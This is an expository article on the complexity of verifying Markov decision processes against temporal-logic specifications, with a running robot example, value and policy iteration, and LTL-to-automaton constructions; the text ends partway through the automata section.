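# The computational complexity of verifying Markov decision processes against probabilistic and temporal specifications

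## What does it mean to verify a Markov decision process, and what counts as hard?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that changes state in steps. At each step, an agent chooses an action, and the current state and that action determine the probability of each possible next state. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and control engineers use them today, and in reinforcement learning they are the standard model of an agent that learns by acting in an environment.

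Verifying an MDP means computing from the model, rather than estimating from trial runs, whether a required behaviour occurs with high enough probability. Researchers developed much of the theory for computer protocols that make random choices. For example, two wireless devices whose transmissions keep colliding can each wait a random time before retrying, and their designer wants to know how likely a message is to get through. A verification algorithm takes the model and a formal statement of the requirement, and returns yes or no. Computational complexity theory measures how much time and memory any such algorithm must use.

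A proof about an MDP applies to a physical machine only as far as the MDP describes that machine correctly, as the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

### States, actions and policies

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function δ and a labelling. If action a is available in state s, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states. The labelling gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "goal" or "crash", which requirements can refer to. Every state has at least one available action, so every run is infinite.

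A robot at a junction can choose between two actions, "short" and "long". Going short leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1. Going long leads to the goal with probability 0.6, back to the junction with probability 0.38 and to a crash with probability 0.02. The goal and the crash each have a single action that changes nothing. The model therefore has three states and four state-action pairs.

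A policy settles the choices. In its most general form it is a function from the whole history (all states visited and actions taken) to a probability distribution over the actions available now. The verification literature also uses the words scheduler, strategy and adversary for the same thing. Policies differ in how much of the history they use:

- A memoryless policy depends on the current state alone. "Always short" and "always long" are the robot's only memoryless policies without randomness.
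- A finite-memory policy keeps one of finitely many modes, updates the mode after each step, and picks the action from the mode and the current state. "Long the first time, short after any return" needs two modes.
- A general history-dependent policy has no such limit. Suppose that on its k-th visit to the junction the robot goes short with probability 1/(k+1). The policy uses infinitely many different distributions, and no finite set of modes can produce them.

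Once a policy fixes every choice, the result is the induced Markov chain, a process in which each state has one distribution over next states. Forejt and colleagues use the finite histories as its states. The probability of extending a history by action a and next state s′ is the probability that the policy picks a after that history, multiplied by δ(s, a)(s′), where s is the last state of the history. This chain is infinite, but for a finite-memory policy, merging histories that end in the same mode and the same last step gives a finite chain. For the policy "long the first time, short after any return", the finite chain needs little more than two copies of the junction, one for each visit, plus the goal and the crash. The probability that the robot returns once and then reaches the goal is 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342.

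### Writing the requirement down

Since runs are infinite, a requirement has to describe infinite sequences, and temporal logic is the usual language for that. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time. Besides "and", "or" and "not" it has four operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that φ holds now or at some later point, G φ that φ holds from now on without exception, and φ U ψ that ψ holds eventually and φ holds at every step until then. An example for the robot is

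G (junction → F goal),

which one reads aloud as "at every moment, if the robot is at the junction, then sooner or later it is at the goal". A run that comes back to the junction three times and then gets through satisfies the formula; a run that ends in a crash does not. A specification adds a threshold. With P≥0.95 in front, the requirement is that the runs satisfying the formula have a total probability of at least 0.95. (Forejt and colleagues state their LTL formulas over the actions in a run, whereas Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, state theirs over the facts true in its states. The algorithms hardly differ.)

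Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the thresholds inside the formula. Each threshold applies to a path property with a single temporal operator, and the result counts as a fact about a state, which a larger formula can use in turn. One of the examples that Forejt and colleagues take from case studies is

¬oper → P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])].

PCTL can express the property "if the system is down, then with probability 1 it reaches a state where its chance of running without a break for the next 100 time units is above 0.99". LTL cannot place the 0.99 threshold inside the formula. However, PCTL cannot put a formula such as G (junction → F goal) under a single threshold, because it contains two temporal operators.

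In the standard semantics of PCTL, each P ranges over all policies separately, even when it is nested inside another P. The inner condition above must therefore hold under every policy from the state reached onward, including policies unrelated to the one that led there.

Qualitative verification checks only whether a probability is 0 or 1, while quantitative verification compares it with any threshold. For the robot, a qualitative question is whether it leaves the junction for good with probability 1 under every policy. The robot could keep taking the long way and returning to the junction forever. In ordinary, non-probabilistic verification, that run alone would be a counterexample, but here it matters only if the set of such runs has positive probability. A quantitative question is whether the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95 under some policy.

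The answer to the qualitative question depends only on which moves are possible. If 0.38 were changed to 0.3 or 0.8, and the other two numbers were adjusted so that all three stayed positive and summed to 1, that answer would stay the same, but the answer to the quantitative question might well change.

Papers differ on what they call "qualitative". Kini and Viswanathan (2017), in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, use the term only for threshold 0 and count threshold 1 as quantitative. The choice makes sense because their hardness results for the quantitative problem already hold at threshold 1, so the difficulty cannot come from an awkward threshold value. But readers have to translate the terms before comparing these results with those of other papers.

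### Every policy, some policy, or this one

Verifying a Markov decision process can mean checking whether every policy meets the specification, whether some policy does, or whether a given policy does.

Suppose the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. The policy "always short" reaches it with probability 0.9, which we can see from the model without calculation, so not every policy meets the requirement. Determining whether some policy does takes more work.

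The literature uses "verification" for several different questions. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call a program with choices correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. Kini and Viswanathan define "the verification question" as whether some scheduler gets the probability above a threshold. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use "verification" for checking a given control strategy and "synthesis" for finding out whether a suitable strategy exists. A complexity result for one of these questions does not automatically apply to another.

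The right question depends on what the choices in the model represent. Forejt and colleagues list several possibilities. The choices may represent an unknown environment, the unpredictable order in which parallel processes run, or details that the modeller left out. In these cases nobody controls the choices, so the designer wants a guarantee for every policy. The choices may also belong to a controller that the designer has yet to build, and then one good policy is enough. Once the controller has been built or trained, the question is only about its policy.

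Two of the questions can be converted into each other by negation. Every run satisfies either ψ or ¬ψ, so the lowest probability of ψ over all policies equals 1 minus the highest probability of ¬ψ. Every policy therefore achieves ψ with probability at least p exactly when no policy achieves ¬ψ with probability above 1 − p. An algorithm that finds the best policy for any LTL formula can also find the worst policy for ψ by finding the best one for ¬ψ. Negation plays the same role in PCTL. The formula P<p [ψ] requires every policy to keep the probability of ψ below p, so its negation ¬P<p [ψ] is true when some policy reaches p or more.

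A counterexample to the claim that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.1 is a policy whose induced Markov chain has a crash probability above 0.1, not a single crash, which is consistent with the claim.

Checking a given policy is a different task because no choices remain. If the policy has finite memory, one builds the finite Markov chain it induces and computes a probability on that chain.

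### The classes

Complexity theory sorts problems, mostly yes-or-no questions, by how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the input length n. The resources needed at length n are those the algorithm uses on the worst input of that length. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n. For each class, the right-hand column of the table gives the smallest listed class that mathematicians have proved to be strictly larger.

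| Class | Problems in it | Proved strictly larger |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | EXPTIME |
| NP | every yes answer has a short certificate, checkable in polynomial time | EXPSPACE |
| PSPACE | solvable in polynomial memory, with no limit on time | EXPSPACE |
| EXPTIME | solvable in time 2 to a polynomial in n | 2EXPTIME |
| EXPSPACE | solvable in memory 2 to a polynomial in n | none in this list |
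| 2EXPTIME | solvable in time 2 to the power of 2 to a polynomial in n | none in this list |

Each class contains the ones above it. An algorithm that uses polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one, so an algorithm that halts must do so within exponential time. PSPACE is therefore contained in EXPTIME, and by the same argument EXPSPACE is contained in 2EXPTIME.

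The strict separations come from the hierarchy theorems of the 1960s. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. A machine with sufficiently more time can take the description of any faster machine as input, simulate that machine on it, and output the opposite answer. It therefore solves a problem that none of the faster machines solves. This proves that P differs from EXPTIME, and EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME, without relying on any unproven conjecture. The analogous theorem for memory separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE.

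Nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes in the table are different, though. Most researchers believe that P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME are all distinct, but the known theorems imply only that at least one of the three inclusions from P to EXPTIME is strict. Time and memory have been especially hard to compare. Ryan Williams showed in 2025 that any computation taking time t can also run in roughly the square root of t memory, a result that the complexity-theory retrospective *year in review 2025* (2025) picked as the highlight of the year. The result doesn't settle whether P equals PSPACE, because the square root of a polynomial is still bounded by a polynomial.

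The class #P also matters where probabilities are involved. It consists of problems of counting how many certificates exist, rather than deciding whether one does. A typical example is counting the ways to assign true and false to n variables that make a logical formula true. Dividing this number by 2^n gives the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula. Exact counting is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because a certificate exists exactly when the count exceeds zero. It can be done with polynomial memory.

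Several announcements in autumn 2026 related to these questions, but none changes the table. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the claims, if correct, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, but would not resolve P versus NP.

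On 23 November both companies released proofs of Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that bears on counting. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus, and which is #P-hard to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that circuits of additions and multiplications that compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, though the proven growth is well short of exponential. An algorithm outside that restricted form could still be fast. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* adds that Anthropic's proof passed a computer check in the proof language Lean but that, according to the company's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

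### Reductions, hardness and the worst case

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A.

Deciding whether some policy satisfies an LTL formula with positive probability is NP-hard, even for MDPs without randomness. The proof is a reduction from the satisfiability of logical formulas. The input is a formula in the variables x₁ to xₙ, written as a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", joined by "and". The corresponding MDP passes through n decision states in turn. At the i-th, the agent chooses between a state labelled tᵢ (xᵢ is true) and a state labelled fᵢ (xᵢ is false), and both lead to the next decision state. After the last choice,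 the process enters a final state and stays there, so the MDP has only 3n + 1 states. In LTL, the example clause becomes F t₁ ∨ F f₂ ∨ F t₃, and the full LTL formula joins all the translated clauses with "and". Some policy satisfies it with positive probability exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Kini and Viswanathan show that for LTL formulas of the simple kind just used, the some-policy question with threshold 0 is NP-complete, so the lower bound from the reduction above is tight. Completeness lets us apply the separation theorems to specific problems. If a 2EXPTIME-complete problem had an exponential-time algorithm, the reductions would give one for every problem in 2EXPTIME, and EXPTIME would equal 2EXPTIME, which the hierarchy theorem rules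 out. For an NP-complete problem, the same argument shows only that it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

Undecidable problems lie beyond all these classes. No algorithm can answer them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it uses. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program halts. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call an algorithmic solution to verification in full generality "hopeless" for similar reasons, and turn to programs with finitely many states. All the questions above are decidable for a finite MDP whose state the policy can see.

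Hardness is a property of infinite families of instances and implies nothing about any particular one. For a single MDP and formula, a program that just prints the correct answer is always fast, though finding that answer may be difficult. The travelling-salesman problem of deciding whether a round trip within a given length exists is NP-complete, even though some large instances have been solved. Eurasia Review reports that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 through 24,978 places in Sweden, and that by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter tour exists, after the equivalent of some 85 years of computing on one processor.

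Upper bounds behave differently. If an algorithm provably runs in polynomial time, the bound covers every input, including the one on the engineer's desk.

### Two sizes, two costs

A verification problem has two inputs, the model and the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis state the complexity in terms of each separately, because programs are usually large and specifications short. Their algorithm for checking an MDP against an LTL formula takes time quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, a difference that a single bound on their combined length would hide. They also prove that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

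If we ignore constants, doubling the number of states multiplies the running time by four. Lengthening the formula from five symbols to six increases the factor that depends on the formula from 2³², about four billion, to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. Checking a model with a million states against a short formula can therefore be routine even when checking a model with ten states against a long formula is infeasible.

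Verification is easier when the policy is fixed. For the induced Markov chain, the same authors give an algorithm whose running time is linear in the chain and only singly exponential in the formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Checking PCTL takes even less time, polynomial in the model and linear in the formula, according to Forejt and colleagues.

These figures depend on how one measures size. Forejt and colleagues count the available choices in the model and the operators in the formula, and they add the bound of each time-bounded operator, such as the 100 in G≤100, to the formula's size. In binary, 100 has only seven digits, but the algorithm still works through 100 steps. If the bound is measured by its number of digits instead, the running time of PCTL model checking becomes exponential in the size of the formula.

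The same issue arises with the model, on a larger scale. A one-page program can describe a robot with thirty on-off switches, which has 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion. An algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states therefore takes time exponential in the length of the program.

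## When can an MDP be checked in polynomial time?

If the input lists every state, action and probability of an MDP, an algorithm can compute in polynomial time the highest and the lowest probability with which a policy reaches a chosen set of states. This problem, reachability, looks narrow, but many other requirements reduce to it. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), they include LTL formulas and long-run average rewards. (For LTL, the reduction first builds a larger MDP out of the model and the formula, and the formula's cost arises there.)

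### The optimality equations

Let x be the robot's highest possible chance of reaching the goal from the junction. Going short gives 0.9. Going long gives 0.6 straight away, and with probability 0.38 it puts the robot back at the junction, where its best chance is x again. Hence

x = max(0.9, 0.6 + 0.38x).

If long is the better action, x = 0.6 + 0.38x, so x = 0.6/0.62, or about 0.968. This exceeds the 0.9 from "always short", so "always long" is the best policy. Some policy therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95, although "always short" does not. Replacing max with min gives 0.9, the lowest probability of reaching the goal under any policy.

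For a general MDP and a set T of target states, the equations for the highest probabilities are:

- x_s = 1 if s is in T
- x_s = 0 if no policy can reach T from s
- x_s = max over the available actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_s′ otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′

The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot may also "wait", which leaves it at the junction. The equation becomes x = max(x, 0.9, 0.6 + 0.38x), and every number from 0.968 to 1 solves it. Forejt and colleagues explain that the true value is the least solution. Waiting also reduces the lowest probability to 0, because a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal. But the equation x = min(x, 0.9, 0.6 + 0.38x) holds for every x from 0 to 0.9. An algorithm therefore has to find the states whose lowest probability is 0 beforehand and set their values to 0. The equations for the lowest probabilities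 then have a unique solution.

### Finding the zeros and ones

A search through the graph of possible moves finds these states without any arithmetic. To find where the highest probability is 0, the algorithm starts with the target set and keeps adding states with an action that can lead into the set. No policy can reach the target from the states left over at the end. To find where the lowest probability is 0, the algorithm adds a state only if all its actions can lead into the set. The junction is never added because of its "wait" action, so its lowest probability is 0.

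Finding the states from which some policy reaches the target with probability 1 takes two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set of candidates, initially all states. The inner loop starts from the target and adds states with an action that may lead to a state already found and cannot lead outside the candidates. The states it finds become the new candidates, and the outer loop repeats until the set stops changing. For the original robot, the first pass drops the crash and keeps the junction. The second pass drops the junction too, because both of its actions may now lead outside the candidates, so no policy reaches the goal with probability 1. Each loop runs at most as many times as there are states.

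We can use a similar search to answer the qualitative question of whether the robot leaves the junction for good with probability 1 under every policy. The target is now "goal or crash". Both actions at the junction may lead there, so no state allows the robot to avoid the target forever, and the answer is yes. A direct calculation also shows this, since the probability of returning k times in a row is at most 0.38^k, which tends to 0.

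### The linear program, and why memory doesn't help

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For the highest reachability probabilities, it minimises the sum of all x_s subject to

x_s ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_s′ for every available action a,

with the zeros and ones fixed as before. For the robot this means making x as small as possible while x ≥ 0.9 and x ≥ 0.6 + 0.38x, which gives 0.968. "Wait" would only add the inequality x ≥ x, and minimising picks out the least solution automatically.

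The linear program has one variable per state and one inequality per state-action pair, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The exact answer also fits in polynomial space. Haddad and Monmege (2016) show in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that its denominator is at most N^N · d^(2N²), where N is the number of states and d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. Writing down a number of that size takes only about 2N² log d + N log N digits.

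The inequalities also show why no policy can gain anything from remembering the past. Suppose the numbers x_s satisfy them, with value 1 at the target. No policy can reach the target from s within zero moves with probability above x_s. If the same holds for n moves, it holds for n + 1, because after any first action the probability of success is at most the weighted average of the values at the next states, which is at most x_s. So x_s bounds the success probability of every policy, including those with memory. A memoryless policy attains the bound by choosing in each state an action that achieves the maximum.

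When actions tie for the maximum, some of them may not give an optimal strategy. "Wait" also achieves the maximum, since x = x, but a robot that always waits never reaches its target. Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem in their iterative algorithm by changing the recorded action only when the probability strictly improves.

Checking every memoryless policy is impractical, since two actions in each of thirty states give 2³⁰ policies, over a billion, even without randomness. The linear program avoids listing them, but it requires all the choices to serve the same goal. If an opponent controls some of the states and tries to keep the process away from the target, the equations contain both max and min. Etessami, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, reports that yes and no answers to the threshold question for such games both have short certificates, but that whether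 the question can be solved in polynomial time is a major open problem.

A limit on the number of moves makes memory useful again. If V(n) is the best value with n moves left, then V(0) = 0 and V(n) = max(0.9, 0.6 + 0.38 × V(n − 1)) for n ≥ 1.

| Moves allowed | Best chance of reaching the goal | Best first action | "Always long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | short | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.942 | long | 0.828 |
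| 3 | 0.958 | long | 0.915 |
| no limit | 0.968 | long | 0.968 |

The best policy goes long until one move remains and then goes short. It has to count.

### PCTL, one subformula at a time

PCTL allows thresholds inside thresholds, and the algorithm works from the inside out. It finds the set of states that satisfy an innermost subformula, treats membership of that set as a new label, and moves on to the next larger subformula. Consider

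P≥0.95 [X P≥0.9 [F goal]].

The inner formula depends on the lowest probability of reaching the goal, which is 1 at the goal, 0.9 at the junction and 0 at the crash, so it holds at the goal and the junction. The outer formula requires that, under every policy, the next state is one of those two with probability at least 0.95. From the junction, this probability is 0.9 after going short and 0.98 after going long, so the outer formula fails there and holds only at the goal.

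To check an until formula φ U ψ, the algorithm turns every state where neither φ nor ψ holds into a dead end and then solves reachability for ψ. If the formula has a bound of k steps, the algorithm runs k rounds of the recursion behind the table.

A formula has no more subformulas than symbols. Checking each subformula takes a set operation, a reachability computation, or k rounds for a step bound of k. The total time is therefore polynomial in the sizes of the model and the formula, provided step bounds are written in unary, with 100 as a hundred strokes. The method also relies on each P ranging over policies separately, so that the set of states satisfying an inner formula doesn't depend on the outer policy. Requiring a single policy for the whole formula makes the problem harder.

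### Can more processors help?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that computing an optimal policy is P-complete for total reward over a finite horizon, discounted reward and long-run average reward. P-completeness is defined using more restricted reductions than polynomial-time ones, typically those limited to logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time reduction could solve the problem itself. If a P-complete problem could be solved in time polynomial in log n on polynomially many processors, where n is the input size, then so could every problem in P. Most researchers doubt that every problem in P can be solved this way, but nobody has ruled it out.

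Even the qualitative reachability question, whether the agent can reach a goal with probability 1, is P-hard on MDPs without cycles. The proof is a reduction from a standard P-complete problem, deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates outputs "true" on given inputs. Each OR gate becomes a state where the agent picks one of the gate's two inputs, and each AND gate becomes a state where a fair coin picks. The true inputs become the goal, and the false inputs become a crash. The agent can then reach the goal with probability 1 exactly when the circuit outputs "true".

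Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that very fast parallel algorithms exist for the deterministic versions of all three problems. In a deterministic model, the best route of 2n moves consists of a best route of n moves to some midpoint and another from there, so an algorithm can repeatedly double the length of the routes it computes. In a probabilistic model, there is no single midpoint, because the first n moves can lead to different states. In practice, many processors can still share the work within each round of an iterative algorithm, but the rounds must run one after another.

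### The algorithms that tools use

Linear programming is exact and runs in polynomial time, but verification tools mostly use other methods. Forejt and colleagues left it out of their benchmarks because it didn't scale to their models, which had 166,000 to 1.9 million states. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), value iteration is the most common choice because it is fast on large models.

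Value iteration starts with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, then applies the optimality equations repeatedly. After n rounds, each state's value is the highest probability of reaching the target within n moves. For the robot, the values are 0.9, 0.942, 0.958 and so on. A variant called Gauss-Seidel uses each new value as soon as it is available, which cut the time on one of Forejt and colleagues' models from 369 to 190 seconds.

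Knowing when to stop is difficult. Tools traditionally stopped when a round changed no value by more than some small ε, but a small change doesn't imply a small error. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) explain in *Sound Value Iteration* that the values approach the answer from one side only and don't show how far away it is.

Haddad and Monmege constructed a chain of 2n + 1 states on which the stopping test fails badly. The process starts in the middle state, where a coin toss moves it one place left or right. From each state between the middle and an end, a toss either moves it one place further from the middle or sends it back there. It stops when it reaches either end. By symmetry, it reaches the left end with probability 1/2. With n = 10, however, value iteration leaves the middle state's value at 0 for nine rounds and raises it to 1/1024 in the tenth. No state's value changes by more than 1/1024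 in that round. With ε = 0.001, the model checker PRISM stopped there and reported a probability of about 0.00098. Set to measure relative change instead, it stopped after 780 rounds at 0.198. PRISM reported convergence without any warning.

Their remedy, interval iteration, adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. This sequence starts at 1 everywhere except in states that cannot reach the target, and the algorithm stops when the two sequences are within ε of each other. For the robot, three rounds give a lower bound of 0.958 and an upper bound of 0.970, which is enough to settle the 0.95 requirement. On the chain, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

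The "wait" action would break this method because the upper value would stay at 1 = max(1, 0.9, 0.98). Haddad and Monmege therefore first find the sets of states where a policy can keep the process forever. To compute maximum probabilities, they merge each set that has a way out into a single state and delete the actions that stay inside it. They combine all sets with no way out and no target into a single failure state. These steps take polynomial time, and the resulting equations have a single solution, to which both sequences converge.

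Rounding errors can still push a computed bound past the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this by proving both the algorithm and a floating-point implementation correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Even with a sound stopping rule, the method is slow in the worst case. Adding one state to each side of the chain roughly doubles the number of rounds.

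Policy iteration starts with any memoryless policy, solves linear equations for that policy's probabilities, and changes the action wherever another would do better. Under "always short", the value at the junction is 0.9. Going long once would give 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.942, so the algorithm switches to "always long", computes its value as 0.968, and stops because going short would now be worse. In Forejt and colleagues' eight benchmark problems, policy iteration never needed more than 52 policies, and in six of them fewer than ten. In 2010, however, John Fearnley constructed MDPs on which it passes through exponentially many policies.

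Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, report that the popular algorithms generally take exponential time in the worst case, while the polynomial-time one is less popular. They compared the algorithms on three benchmark sets with two model checkers, in both exact arithmetic and floating-point arithmetic, which *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* also covers. They recommend value iteration, including its "optimistic" variant, as a sensible default, with other algorithms preferable in particular settings. The optimistic variant guesses an upper bound and tests it against the inequalities of the linear program. For the robot, a guess of 0.97 is a proven upper bound because it satisfies both inequalities: it is at least 0.9 and at least 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.97 = 0.9686.

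Policy iteration has a much better guarantee when rewards lose value over time. In a discounted MDP, a reward received after n steps counts for γⁿ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration then stops after a number of iterations of order

(S²A / (1 − γ)) · log(S / (1 − γ))

for S states and A actions, as Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, report. For a fixed γ, this makes the algorithm strongly polynomial: the number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. Value iteration lacks this property, according to *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017). It does take polynomial time for a fixed γ if the digits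 count towards the input size, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, showed.

Ye's theorem doesn't apply to reachability, which has no discount, and its bound grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Adding a discount would change the quantity being computed. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to reach its goal after 100 steps would get a value of about 0.37 rather than 1.

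### A horizon written in binary

Value iteration takes exactly H rounds to find the highest probability of reaching a target within H moves. As with the step bounds in PCTL, the number of rounds is polynomial in the input length if H is written in unary and exponential if it is written in binary, where a thirty-digit H can require a billion rounds.

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that there is, in general, no shortcut that skips most of the rounds. Given an MDP, a horizon H in binary and an action, deciding whether that action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete, both for total reward and for reaching a target within H steps. Since P and EXPTIME are provably different, neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The best previous lower bound was P-hardness, from 1987.

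For the robot, *long* is the best action whenever two or more moves remain, so there is no need to recompute it at each step. In the hard instances, the best action keeps changing with the number of moves left. One can evaluate a fixed policy with a short description over H steps in polynomial memory. Balaji and colleagues' theorem implies that optimal policies cannot always have such a description with a small induced chain, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

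To prove hardness, they had to make an MDP with few states imitate a computation that may use exponentially much memory. Unfolding the MDP over H steps gives an exponentially deep model, but each layer has only as many states as the original, too few to hold the memory. So they store its contents in the digits of the probabilities. They translate the computation into a short list of commands that uses only addition and max and repeats H times, and then turn each variable into a state. The command

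x ← max(x + y, y + y)

becomes a state x with two actions. One leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and the other leads to y for certain. Suppose the list also contains y ← x + x, both commands read the old values, and x starts at 0 and y at 1. After two repetitions x is 2 and y is 4. Dividing by 2² gives 1/2 and 1, which are the highest probabilities of being in state y after exactly two steps, starting from x and from y. Each round of value iteration carries out one repetition of the program. A further reduction replaces "after exactly H steps" by "within H steps".

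The theorem concerns the choice of the first action. Balaji and colleagues left open the exact complexity of deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward within a horizon written in binary. An easier, qualitative question is whether some policy reaches the target within H steps with probability 1. This is decidable in polynomial time, even when H is written in binary. The question becomes PSPACE-complete if the policy must reach the target after exactly H steps.

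Discounting also removes the difficulty. Tseng's *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems whose discount factor is bounded away from 1, with a running time proportional to log H, where H is the horizon. In these problems, distant rewards count for so little that lengthening an already long horizon hardly affects the first decision.

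## Why does a temporal-logic formula cost up to two exponentials?

The standard algorithm for LTL turns the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run of the MDP step by step and tracks which parts of the formula still have to be satisfied. It then combines the automaton with the MDP and computes a reachability probability in the combined model. This takes polynomial time in the size of the combined model, but the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states at each step, can add one exponential, and making that automaton deterministic can add the second.

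### From formula to automaton

The usual machine for infinite runs is the Büchi automaton. At each step it reads a letter, the set of basic facts true in the MDP's current state, and moves to a next automaton state. It may be nondeterministic, so the same automaton state and letter can allow several next states. The automaton accepts a run of the MDP if at least one allowed sequence of moves visits states marked as accepting infinitely often.

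Each state of the automaton for an LTL formula is a set of subformulas that must hold from now on. If the set contains F goal and the current letter lacks "goal", F goal stays in the set for the next step. If the set contains F goal ∨ F crash, the automaton chooses one of the two and carries it forward. The accepting states rule out runs that carry F goal forever without reaching the goal.

The first exponential comes from the number of sets of subformulas. A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, which can form up to 2^n sets. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis quote a bound of 2^O(n) states for the automaton built from the formula, where O(n) means at most a constant times n.

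### Why guessing fails when chance moves next

Non-probabilistic verification can use this automaton directly because it can search for a bad run of the system and a successful series of automaton choices at the same time. In an MDP, however, random outcomes determine part of the run after the automaton has made its choice.

Suppose the robot at the junction has to satisfy F goal ∨ F crash. Without the "wait" action, it does so with probability 1 under every policy. An automaton that chooses at the first step whether to check for the goal or for the crash accepts the right runs, because there is a correct choice for every run that ends in one of the two places. But in the combined model, the choice comes while the robot is still at the junction. Choosing the goal succeeds with probability at most 0.968, and choosing the crash with probability at most 0.1, so the combined model gives 0.968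 instead of the correct answer, 1.

The combined model can underestimate the highest probability but never overestimate it, because a successful series of choices proves that the run satisfies the formula (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025, *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*).

A deterministic automaton avoids this problem because it has only one next state for each state and letter. For automata on finite words, the standard subset construction produces a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of all states the original could be in, so m states become at most 2^m. For infinite words, this set isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether one run visits accepting states infinitely often or whether different runs visit them at different times, each only finitely often.

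Deterministic Büchi automata also can't express every LTL formula. Forejt and colleagues give the example F G a, "from some point on, always a". If a deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula existed, it would accept every word that ends in a's forever, so after any finite prefix, enough a's would bring it to an accepting state. We could then build an infinite word by repeatedly adding a's until the automaton reaches an accepting state and then adding one other letter. The automaton would accept this word, which violates the formula because the other letter occurs infinitely often.

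Deterministic Rabin automata overcome this with a richer acceptance condition, made up of pairs of state sets (L, K). A run succeeds if, for some pair, it visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. For F G a, it is enough to have two states that record whether the last letter was a, with the "no" state in L and the "yes" state in K. Shmuel Safra showed in 1988 how to turn any Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(m log m) states. Since m can be exponential in the length of the formula, the Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in that length.

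### A specification that has to remember a set of words

Some formulas really do need that many states. Suppose a process displays a series of n-bit words, each preceded by the marker #. At some point it displays the marker $, once, followed by a final n-bit word. The requirement is that the final word has appeared before. If the label "one" holds whenever the current bit is 1, and Xⁱ stands for i copies of X, the formula is

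F (# ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ), where Cᵢ is Xⁱ one ↔ F ($ ∧ Xⁱ one).

The formula is true exactly when, after some #, each of the n bits matches the corresponding bit after $. For n = 5, the formula has fewer than 70 symbols, not counting brackets.

A nondeterministic automaton guesses which earlier word will reappear after $, stores its n bits, reads on to $, and compares the stored bits with the word that follows. For n = 5, 127 states are enough.

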